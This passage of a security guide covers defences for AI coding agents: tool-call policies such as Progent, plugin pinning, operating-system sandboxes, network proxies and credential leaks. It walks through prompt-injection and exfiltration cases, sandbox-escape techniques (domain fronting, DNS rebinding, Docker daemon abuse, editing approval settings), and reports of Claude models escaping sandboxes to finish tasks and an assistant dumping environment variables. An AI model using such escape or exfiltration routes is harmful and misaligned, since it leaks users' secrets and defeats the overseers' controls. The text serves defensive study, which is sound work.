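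The study found 15 security issues. Combining them let the researchers run arbitrary commands in five of the eight agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four, without any user action or approval. The researchers withheld the product names while vendors worked on fixes. The agents have changed since 2025, but the same type of failure has kept appearing. In June 2026, Adversa AI used shell tricks that have been public for decades to get dangerous commands past the checks of ten of eleven open-source agents, according to The Hacker News' *GuardFall Exposes Open-Source AI Coding Agents to Decades-Old Shell Injection Risks* (2026).

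Novee Security examined the command validators, the code that decides whether a command may run, in the large commercial agents. It presented its findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists them. In Google's Gemini CLI, the researchers bypassed the restrictions on execution and could steal credentials. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the top of the standard severity scale, and changed what the program trusts when it runs without a user present. In Claude Code, prompt injection led to code execution and credential theft, and Anthropic issued several patches.

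Codex had a different weakness. The agent could write to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that it reads in later sessions, so a single injection could also affect those sessions. OpenAI hardened the affected workflows and now documents the file as untrusted input. One agent in Lee and colleagues' study kept its approval settings in a project file that it could edit, so an attacker could get it to turn off its own approval prompts. An agent should not be able to write to any file that sets its instructions or permissions.

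*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) argues that a command policy should consider the exact invocation, including its arguments, directory, configuration and possible side effects. That would be the correct test, but somebody would have to work out these details for every program on the machine. Doing so is feasible for just the tools in the bug-fixing example.

### Progent: rules for every tool call

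Even a narrow tool may give an agent more access than a task requires. For example, an agent fixing one bug doesn't need to be able to read every issue. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy written for the current task. The check runs in ordinary software between the agent and its tools, without a language model.

A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet its conditions. The conditions can compare values, look for a value in a list, measure the length of an array or match text against a pattern, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". A rule can also specify whether to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message when a call is blocked. By default, the agent gets a message with an explanation of the refusal and an instruction to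 continue the task another way.

Progent handles a call in four steps:

1. It selects the rules for the requested tool.
2. It tries the "forbid" rules first. If the conditions of any of them hold, it blocks the call.
3. It then tries the "allow" rules. If the conditions of any of them hold, the call goes through unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

A policy for the bug fix could look like this, in simplified notation (Progent itself stores rules in a format called JSON Schema):

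```
allow  read_issue      when { number == 412 }
allow  search_code     when { true }
allow  read_file       when { true }
forbid read_file       when { path match "(^|/)\.env" }
allow  edit_file       when { path match "^(src|tests)/" }
allow  run_tests       when { test_name match "^[A-Za-z0-9_]+$" }
allow  propose_change  when { true }
```

If the agent also has a shell and a tool for posting comments, Progent blocks both because no rule mentions them. The pattern for `run_tests` excludes semicolons and hyphens, so the argument can't start a second command or be read as an option. The pattern for `edit_file` checks only the path's text, so the tool must still resolve links and `..` steps. Rules can't count calls, so either the tool itself must enforce the limit of one pull request, or a policy update must withdraw the permission after its first use.

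The policy also mistakenly lets `search_code` return passwords from `.env` files, even though it forbids the agent to open those files. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when writing them by hand.

### Who writes the policy, and who may change it?

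Few users would write such rules for every request, so Progent has a language model write them. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any untrusted text. Organisations can add fixed rules, which Progent applies first, so the task policy cannot allow a call that the fixed rules forbid.

The first policy may be too strict or too loose, because the agent learns what the task requires as it works. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It makes this decision from the user's request and the call, without seeing the result, which could contain an attack. If an update seems needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, so an attacker's text in the result can influence the proposal.

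Progent therefore compares the two policies before it applies the new one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so that it allows nothing that P did not. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other update is an expansion and requires approval, even if it also removes some permissions. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver searches for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If none exists, the update is a narrowing. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

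In the bug-fixing example, if the issue shows that the crash comes from one module, an update that limits `edit_file` to that module is a narrowing. If the crash comes from an outdated library instead, the agent may need to edit the list of dependencies, and allowing that is an expansion. Adding the comment tool in response to the planted instructions is also an expansion. The solver correctly flags both expansions but cannot determine which is legitimate. The approver makes that decision, and may be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

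### How well does Progent work?

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. Unless otherwise noted in the table, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, served as the agent and also wrote the policies.

| Test | Attack success rate without a defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
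| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Agent Security Bench, rules improved by hand | 70.3% | 0% |

On both benchmarks, utility stayed close to its level without a defence. A simpler defence, which removes whole tools before the task begins, reduced utility more and stopped fewer attacks because it doesn't restrict the arguments passed to each tool. For example, it must either withhold the email tool or let the agent email anyone.

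The researchers had set Progent to accept every expansion, as a careless user might, so the 1.0% figure does not test monotonic confinement. The attack success rate was slightly lower when Progent refused all expansions. The 1.0% figure does show that GPT-4o usually wrote policies that did not allow the attacker's action, even after it had read the attacker's text. But the attacks were fixed texts, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who tailors text to the model that updates the policy.

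When a person reviewed Progent's policy updates, the attack success rate fell to 0%. Ordinary users would probably do worse than that reviewer, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. Progent would at least interrupt its users less often, because only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's access.

On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as inserting a back door in `src/`, and attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

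None of these results shows that Progent can secure a shell, which AgentDojo does not include. Progent could treat the shell as another tool and match patterns against the command text, but a rule that allows every command beginning with `git show` would repeat the mistake in Codex. The solver could prove that an update permits fewer command strings, but not that those strings do less. Progent can also run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but it then misses any built-in tools that bypass the proxy. Covering those tools requires adding Progent to the agent's code.

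### Checking that a tool is the one the user approved

A policy identifies a tool by name, so it is only useful if the code that runs under that name is the code the user agreed to install. Developers extend coding agents with plugins, which are packages that add tools or instructions. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run with all the user's permissions and no sandbox, and that their updates are not verified. Someone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in its repository at that moment.

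Pinning is the usual remedy. A reviewer approves one version of the plugin, and the marketplace records that version's commit hash, an identifier that Git calculates from the content and that changes if anyone alters the code. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to enforce the pin. Each agent requested the approved version from Git but never checked which version it received.

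Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) explains one method, which was to create a branch (a named line of development) whose name looked like a commit hash. If automatic updates were on, the malicious version installed without a click. The attack did not need to fool the model, so training the model to resist manipulation or filtering incoming text would not have helped.

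The agents should have read the hash of the installed version and stopped if it differed from the pin. Only the agent can do this check reliably, because it uses the pin to install code on the user's machine. Marketplaces could refuse plugins from hosts that permit misleading branch names, but AIR Security notes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not stop the variant that affects Gemini CLI. According to Sakis, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September, but Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI, which Google had discontinued, was not going to get one.

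The attacker must control a plugin's repository, which is harder than posting a bug report. AIR Security says it had earlier found 925 skills, small add-ons for agents, that attackers could take over through their repositories and that affected 134,000 agents. The firm sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has an interest in such figures, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its account of the flaw.

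### Does coding require an open-ended shell?

The main objection to narrow tools is that nobody can list in advance everything a programmer might need to do. Fixing a bug may involve installing an old version of a library, measuring memory use or writing a short script to reproduce the crash. Building a separate tool for each task would be slow and would still leave gaps. Users who run into those gaps tend to remove the restrictions, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts.

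The tools in the bug-fixing example already amount to a shell, because the agent can edit files in `tests/` and then run the tests. An attacker who injects instructions can have the agent write a "test" that executes any code. The limits on `edit_file` and `read_file` do not apply to that code, which can open any file the test process can reach. The test's environment variables contain no secrets only because the harness started the process without them, which no rule about tool names or arguments could ensure.

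The objection is persuasive for running code but much less so for actions that affect other people or services. Reading an issue, opening a pull request and publishing a release are a short list of known actions, and a typed tool can perform each with little loss of flexibility. A reasonable division would let the agent run any command in a confined environment that holds no credentials, but require it to use narrow tools for any action that reaches outside that environment.

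Two flaws in Codex show why confinement has to come from the operating system. In Fogel's case, the approved Git commands ran outside the sandbox, so one oversight in the allowlist gave the attacker the user's full rights. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* describes a later flaw in which Codex again failed to ask for approval before running a Git command that could write files. But that error left the filesystem sandbox on, and on macOS and Linux the default sandbox can block writes outside the permitted locations. The operating system checks each file when a program tries to open it, so it does not have to predict from a command's text what the command will do.

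## How is a shell confined, and what must the boundary cover?

A confined shell can still run any command, but the operating system limits the files and network addresses the command can reach. If an attacker gets the bug-fixing agent to run a hostile "test", the test should be unable to read secrets or send them anywhere. The sandbox achieves this only if its rules cover every way to reach the secrets and every way to send data out, including through other programs on the same machine.

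### What happens when a sandboxed command opens a file or a connection?

A program cannot open a file by itself. It has to ask the kernel through a system call, and the kernel can refuse. Suppose the agent runs `npm test` in a sandbox, and a planted test script tries to read the maintainer's SSH key:

1. The harness starts the shell through a launcher, which attaches the sandbox's rules to the process before any command runs.
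2. The shell starts `npm`, which starts the test script. Each new process inherits the rules and cannot remove them.
3. The script asks the kernel to open the key file.
4. The kernel applies the rules. If they put the home directory off limits, the kernel returns an error instead of the file.

Sandboxing suits a shell because the programs a command starts inherit its limits. The same limits apply whether a script uses `cat`, Python or a program it has just compiled. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the guide to Claude Code's sandbox, notes that they apply to programs such as `npm` and `terraform` when a command starts them.

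Network rules need an extra component, because users want to approve names such as `registry.npmjs.org`, while the kernel works with numeric addresses. Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct network access and leaves only a Unix socket (a connection between two processes on the same computer) to a proxy outside the sandbox. When a program requests a host, the proxy relays the traffic if the name is on an allowlist, and prompts the user for approval if the name is new. A hostile command cannot change the proxy's rules, because the proxy runs outside the sandbox. A program that doesn't use the proxy cannot reach the network.

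Codex is stricter by default. Its local sandbox gives commands no network access unless the user turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Commands then have unrestricted access unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature. The proxy lets commands reach only the external hosts the user has listed, and it blocks addresses on the machine itself and on private networks.

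Both products let commands write to the project folder but not to most of the rest of the disk. Reading is a bigger problem in Claude Code, because its default rules let commands read credential files. A user can prevent this by denying reads of the home directory and then allowing reads of the project folder again.

File rules do not protect environment variables, so the harness has to remove secrets from them before it launches a command. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, reports that Codex rebuilds the environment from a short list of permitted variables, so keys in the user's shell do not reach the agent's commands.

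### What does each kind of sandbox share with the host?

Claude Code and Codex both confine the shell with mechanisms that come with the operating system or are easy to add to it. On macOS they use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that restricts a process to the operations its profile permits. On Linux they use bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the file system. Files outside that view are invisible to the process.

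Sandboxes often combine bubblewrap with two other Linux mechanisms, or use them instead of it. Landlock lets a program without administrator rights give up access to files and network ports. Seccomp filters system calls, so a sandbox can block whole categories of calls that a build doesn't need. Codex adds seccomp to bubblewrap by default.

A container packages a program with its own set of files and runs it on the host's kernel. gVisor, a Google project, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's. This second kernel runs as an ordinary process and handles the program's system calls itself. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. It is kept apart from the host by a hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines. Firecracker runs small virtual machines that start quickly.

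The start-up times in this table are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng, who built the research system Sandlock:

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Kernel | Low, no comparable figure | Built into macOS; cannot filter the network by domain |
| bubblewrap | Kernel, and the folders placed in its view | 30 ms | Ubuntu 24.04 and later block a feature it needs until an administrator permits it |
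| Landlock and seccomp, as in Sandlock | Kernel, and the file system subject to rules | 6 ms | Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | Kernel | 300 ms | Needs an image that contains the project's tools |
| gVisor | A reduced part of the kernel | 200 ms | Slows system calls and can cause trouble for some build tools |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hypervisor and hardware | 100 ms | Needs hardware support for virtualisation |

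The second column matters most for security. Codex's process sandbox shares the host's kernel, as a container does (Vaughan, 2026), so one exploitable kernel flaw could defeat either. The kernel meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access, but the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, too many for anyone to verify in full. gVisor and virtual machines let hostile code reach less of the host's kernel.

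Strong isolation need not add much start-up delay, because the harness can start one container or virtual machine and use it for the whole session. If an agent instead ran 200 commands, each in a new container, it would spend a minute waiting, compared with just over a second in Sandlock. The drawback of sharing one container or virtual machine is that a hostile command can interfere with later ones in the same session.

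Tools that don't work in the sandbox cause more trouble, because users and products respond by running commands outside it. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing it among the commands that run outside. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it without one, and the only remaining safeguard is the user, who may be tired of approval prompts. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default prints a warning and runs commands unconfined. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and should do so for agents that work unattended.

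Nesting one sandbox inside another can also fail. Codex's Linux sandbox may not start inside a Docker container. If it doesn't, OpenAI advises users to turn it off and rely on the container for isolation. A malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, so OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

### Sandlock: fixed rules in the kernel, the rest in a supervisor

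*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox designed for the short commands that agents run. The sandbox separates rules by when they can be decided. Whether a program may read `/usr` is known before the program starts, so Sandlock gives that rule to Landlock and the kernel enforces it on its own. The address a program will connect to is known only when it tries, so the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor process outside the sandbox decides whether to allow it.

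A program can exploit the pause in a call because the call contains only a pointer to the address, which stays in the program's memory. If the supervisor read the address, approved it and let the call continue, the kernel would read that memory again, and by then another part of the program could have changed the address. File tools have the same weakness when they check a symbolic link and then look it up a second time. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. It refuses any call it cannot safely decide on.

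The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing a project's packages requires the network, but running its tests usually does not, so the harness can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng treat the program's name only as a signal for such changes, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex similarly allows network access and any user-configured secrets during set-up, then removes the secrets and runs the agent offline by default.

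Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a Linux workstation with a six-core processor:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Writes per second to Redis, a database | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Round trip of a small network message that the supervisor checks | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs (no supervisor) |

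An extra 35 microseconds is negligible for an agent whose language model calls take 0.1 to 10 seconds. The Redis result is less informative about coding, because a build opens thousands of files while a running database opens few. Sandlock's default method for holding back file changes until the harness accepts or discards them sends many of those file operations through the supervisor, and the Redis test does not measure that overhead.

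The evidence for security is thinner than the evidence for speed. Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, such as whether it stopped a program from reading a file outside its permitted folders. These checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they did not include determined attempts to bypass the rules. Sandlock is not designed to stop attacks on the kernel itself, and Wang and Zheng still recommend small virtual machines where hostile users share a computer. Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` ran without changes once they had access to their temporary folders.

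### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limits network access but not file access, the planted test cannot send the SSH key anywhere, but it can add a line to the maintainer's shell start-up file. The next time the maintainer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox, with full network access. If the sandbox instead limits file writes but not network access, the test can't change the start-up file, but it can read the key and upload it immediately.

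Restricting what the agent can read remains useful even when its commands have no network access. The bug-fixing agent opens pull requests through a tool that works outside the sandbox by design. If the agent can read a password file, it can put the contents in the proposed code, where the public can see them.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which both limits would have mattered. A red-team researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like an ordinary list of set-up tasks, but one step had Claude Code read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

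The instructions came from the user, so a classifier that judges actions by the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the upload. All 24 thefts came from one prompt written by a professional, so they do not give a general success rate.

Companies do not always apply these limits to the containers that host their agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that IBM researchers ran on proprietary products in 2025. One product was an assistant that fixes bugs reported in GitHub issues, much like the maintainer's agent. A hostile issue could make it run arbitrary commands despite a command allowlist. From inside its container, the testers connected to their own server and found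 they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the service.

The other product let users build chatbots that could run Python. Its container placed no limits on outgoing connections, and its environment variables revealed the addresses of internal services. Files persisted between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data. During the review, Eykholt and colleagues learned that a development team had relied on the existing cloud infrastructure because it had hosted ordinary applications safely. Unlike those applications, which offer fixed functions, an agent will write and run new code for whoever controls its input.

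A boundary can also have gaps inside a single product. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and when the agent controls the screen, it uses the real desktop. A user who sets the sandbox to stop `cat` from reading a file should check that the permission rules also block the built-in reader.

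### How can an approved destination carry data out?

A proxy's domain allowlist limits where data may go but not whose account receives it. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine whose allowlist must include `api.anthropic.com` because the product depends on it.

The attacker's file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain. The attacker got the files even though the virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed.

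Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as granting access to every function the domain offers. It added a proxy that intercepts requests to its API and passes only those carrying the session token issued to the virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. An attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

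Few services allow such a precise fix, because the owner of the sandbox rarely also owns the destination. Approving `github.com` lets an agent download a library, but it may also let hostile code send data to a repository the attacker controls. Package registries also accept uploads. Anthropic warns against approving such broad domains.

Encryption creates another gap because Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the host name the program supplies and does not look inside the encrypted connection. A program can give the proxy an approved name and then, inside the encrypted traffic, ask for a different site on the same hosting network. This technique, called domain fronting, works because some large hosting networks serve many customers from the same machines.

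A proxy that decrypts traffic can close this gap and apply finer rules. Sandlock can restrict requests by method, host and path, so a policy could let the agent download packages from a registry but not publish any. For encrypted sites, programs in the sandbox must trust a substitute certificate that lets the proxy read their traffic, and some programs reject it. The proxy can then also read the passwords and tokens sent through it, which makes it an attractive target.

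The owner of a domain can also use DNS rebinding, which means pointing the domain at a public address during the check and at a machine on the victim's private network a moment later. Codex looks up each name and blocks those that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Sandlock looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps using that result.

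The bug-fixing agent needs to reach very few network destinations. It can download packages from one registry during set-up and then run the tests with no network access. A narrow tool outside the sandbox can open the pull request. Agents that research unfamiliar problems on the web need to reach far more destinations, so either their allowlist grows until it includes somewhere an attacker can receive data, or they constantly interrupt the user for approval.

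### Three products with three different boundaries

Anthropic chose the isolation for each of its products based partly on what the user can judge. Claude.ai, its chat service, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after each session. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's machine because Anthropic assumes that developers can understand a shell command when asked about one. Cowork's users often cannot, so it runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store.

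Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the agent could not explain the problem, so Anthropic moved the loop that queries the model to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local connectors, programs that link the agent to other software such as databases. Anthropic considers the effect of moving the loop minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. But the connectors now run on the host like any other installed program, and users or administrators have to decide which to trust.

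Isolation also hid the agent from companies' security teams. Many companies install software that monitors each computer for signs of intrusion. That software cannot inspect the programs inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Some failures happened before any sandbox was in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws to Anthropic in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a repository's settings defined a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment. If a developer opened the repository just to review a change, the attacker's command would run before the trust question appeared. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs such settings.

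Anthropic concludes that established components such as hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up, while the parts it wrote itself failed. That is plausible, since attackers have tested the older components for years, but it comes from the company's own account of the incidents it knows about. Few competitors have offered anything comparable. Simon Willison, who often complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough to be trusted, praised Anthropic's account as an exception (Willison, 2026).

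### Files that leave the sandbox

The hook in the hostile repository worked because Claude Code treated a project's settings as data when they were really a program. The same confusion lets agents affect the host without breaking out of a sandbox. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security described seven flaws in four products: Codex, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case the agent stayed within its limits, and a trusted program outside the sandbox did the damage for it. Apart from the flaw in Codex's command allowlist, the findings support four design rules:

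| Design rule | What went wrong | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | The macOS profile permitted everything it did not specifically forbid | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| Treat project configuration as executable code | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| | Hook settings in the project ran commands outside the sandbox | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
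| | Git settings escaped protection because their folder had an unexpected name | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Block privileged local services | The agent could give work to Docker's background service, which the sandbox did not confine | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| Apply the same policy to host programs that read the agent's files | An editor extension ran a Python interpreter that the agent had modified | Cursor | Fixed |

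When a boundary denies by default, a forgotten entry causes an error instead of an escape. An operating system offers thousands of ways to start programs and reach services, and anyone who lists the forbidden ones has to know them all, including those added by the next update. The drawback of denying by default is that legitimate tools break until somebody adds the permissions they need. OpenAI reduces this breakage on macOS by maintaining a set of permissions for common tools, which is narrower than allowing access to all the system folders.

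Project configuration is dangerous because modern editors automatically find interpreters, load tasks and scan Git repositories with the user's rights. Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only even inside a project that the agent may edit, and if `.git` points to another location, it protects that too. The agent then cannot commit from within the sandbox, so commits need approval or a separate tool. A list of protected names has the usual weakness of a denylist, because a new editor feature may read a file that is not on it. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes automation, and recording whether the user, the repository or the agent made each file.

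An agent with access to a privileged local service can use it to bypass all the limits on the agent. Docker's background service usually has extensive rights on the host and can start containers with access to the host's files, so an agent that can send it requests has much of the same power. Anthropic's guide similarly warns about letting sandboxed commands contact Docker. Many projects need Docker for their tests, but running the `docker` command outside the sandbox creates the same problem. It is safer to run the agent and a separate Docker service together in a virtual machine, where the service has no power over the host.

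The rule about host programs applies most widely, because the agent also writes ordinary source code. If the maintainer downloads the agent's branch and runs the tests on an unprotected laptop, a test planted by an attacker runs with the maintainer's full rights, so the sandbox has only delayed the attack. To prevent this, the maintainer can run the tests and the editor's helper programs under the same limits as the agent, for example by moving the whole development environment into a container with restricted network access. Reading the changes before running anything also helps, but only if the reader notices the hostile lines.

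Google classed the two Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would have to deceive a user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Ranking such flaws below those that need no action from the victim makes some sense, but developers routinely open unfamiliar repositories, and a trusted project can still contain a stranger's bug report. Pillar has a reason to stress the danger because it sells software that monitors agents on company computers, but the fixes for Cursor and Codex show that other vendors took the same class of problem seriously.

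### Why stronger isolation matters as models get better at hacking

None of these escapes required the agent to find a flaw in the kernel. In the past, an attacker exploiting such a flaw had to prepare the exploit in advance for a machine they could not see. A prompt-injected agent with enough skill can inspect the machine from inside and devise its own attack, so the planted text only needs to give it the goal. The model might refuse, but the sandbox should still contain the agent if it doesn't.

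The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulation and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

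*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could escape from containers. Each model had a shell in a container with a known weakness and was asked to read a file on the machine outside. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so successful escapes did no harm. The weaknesses ranged from careless settings to kernel flaws. Leading models from 2025 did well on the easy tasks but solved none at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once.

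The result means that a configuration mistake or a late security update is now much more likely to matter. It does not mean that current models can escape from any container, because the researchers had put a weakness in every container in the benchmark. The original runs often cost about a dollar each, so repeated attempts are cheap. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

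A skilled model can try to get past a boundary even when there is no attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox to help them finish their assigned task. Better alignment might make such escapes rarer, but a more capable model is also better at finding a route nobody thought to block.

For an agent that works unattended in a build system and reads bug reports from strangers, a new virtual machine for each task is worth the extra tenth of a second and the work of maintaining an image. On a laptop, a process sandbox with no access to the home directory and little or no network access is a reasonable compromise while the developer is present. Both choices still require examining the deliberate openings in the boundary. In the Cowork attack, the virtual machine's isolation held, but the stolen files left through a destination that Anthropic had approved.

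## How can an agent use credentials it never holds?

Even a confined agent usually has to log in to something. The bug-fixing agent needs a repository token to open its pull request, and the harness needs an API key to call the language model. In the original attack, both secrets were in environment variables, where one command could print them. A credential proxy keeps them in a process outside the sandbox and adds the right one to each request after it leaves the agent.

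### How secrets leak from a shell

Programs inherit environment variables, so a key that a developer sets in a shell start-up file reaches the agent, the commands it runs and the scripts those commands start, without anyone deciding to share it. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes a wrapper that removes variables that look like credentials before Claude Code starts.

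Removing a key from each command's environment is not enough if the harness keeps the key in its own environment. On Linux, a process can normally read the environment of the same user's other processes through `/proc`, and with sufficient rights it can read their memory too. The sandbox therefore has to hide other processes as well as files.

Configuration files are another common source of leaked credentials. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect tools to agents. It verified that 2,117 still worked. Some quick-start guides tell developers to paste credentials into these files.

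Programs that are already logged in can leak credentials too. The command `gh auth token` prints the token that GitHub's command-line program uses. A flaw in the editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, also exposed credentials. When a developer opened a folder, the extension started any MCP tool listed there without asking, and the tool inherited the developer's live AWS credentials. Amazon has since fixed the consent step.

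Agents also make new copies of secrets. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses "Don't ask again", the product saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found such files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in Git histories, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts.

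Whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that runs the model. Roleke, a developer, planted realistic secrets in six projects and recorded what Codex and Claude Code sent to their providers. When asked to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. This puts the secret on another company's servers, even though the provider is not an attacker.

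### From a poisoned package to an ordinary code review

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, in an attack known as s1ngularity. According to the Nx team's account, a script ran when a developer installed the package. It collected tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded them to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. The script also looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks turned off and prompted it to search the disk for valuable files.

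The s1ngularity attackers' script gave the agent its instructions directly, so they did not need prompt injection. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* points out that a coding agent runs with the user's file permissions and credentials, so any malware that can start the agent can use it as a capable search tool. A network allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped the uploads.

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that ran in GitHub Actions. An outsider could put instructions in a pull request title, an issue or a comment and get the agent to post credentials from the build environment back to GitHub. This is almost exactly the bug-report attack. The name is a pun on the "command and control" servers that direct malware, but here attackers need no server of their own because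 GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen secrets.

In November 2026, a coding assistant leaked live passwords without any attacker involved, so a filter that looks for hostile text would have found nothing. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and read all of the computer's environment variables instead. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the leaked secrets included production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The account rests partly on the assistant's own "confession", which is weak evidence of why it behaved that way.

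An agent can also give away more than it is asked for. *Phishing the agent* (Daly, 2026) describes a test by researchers at Okta, an identity management company, in which a mock website asked an agent for an email address. The agent supplied the address, a password, an API key and a GitHub token. The researchers used an "uncensored" model, so the result doesn't show how often mainstream agents would do this.

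### What does a credential proxy do?

Docker's *Manage credentials* documents a proxy for sandboxed coding agents. Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs in such a sandbox and asks GitHub for the text of an issue:

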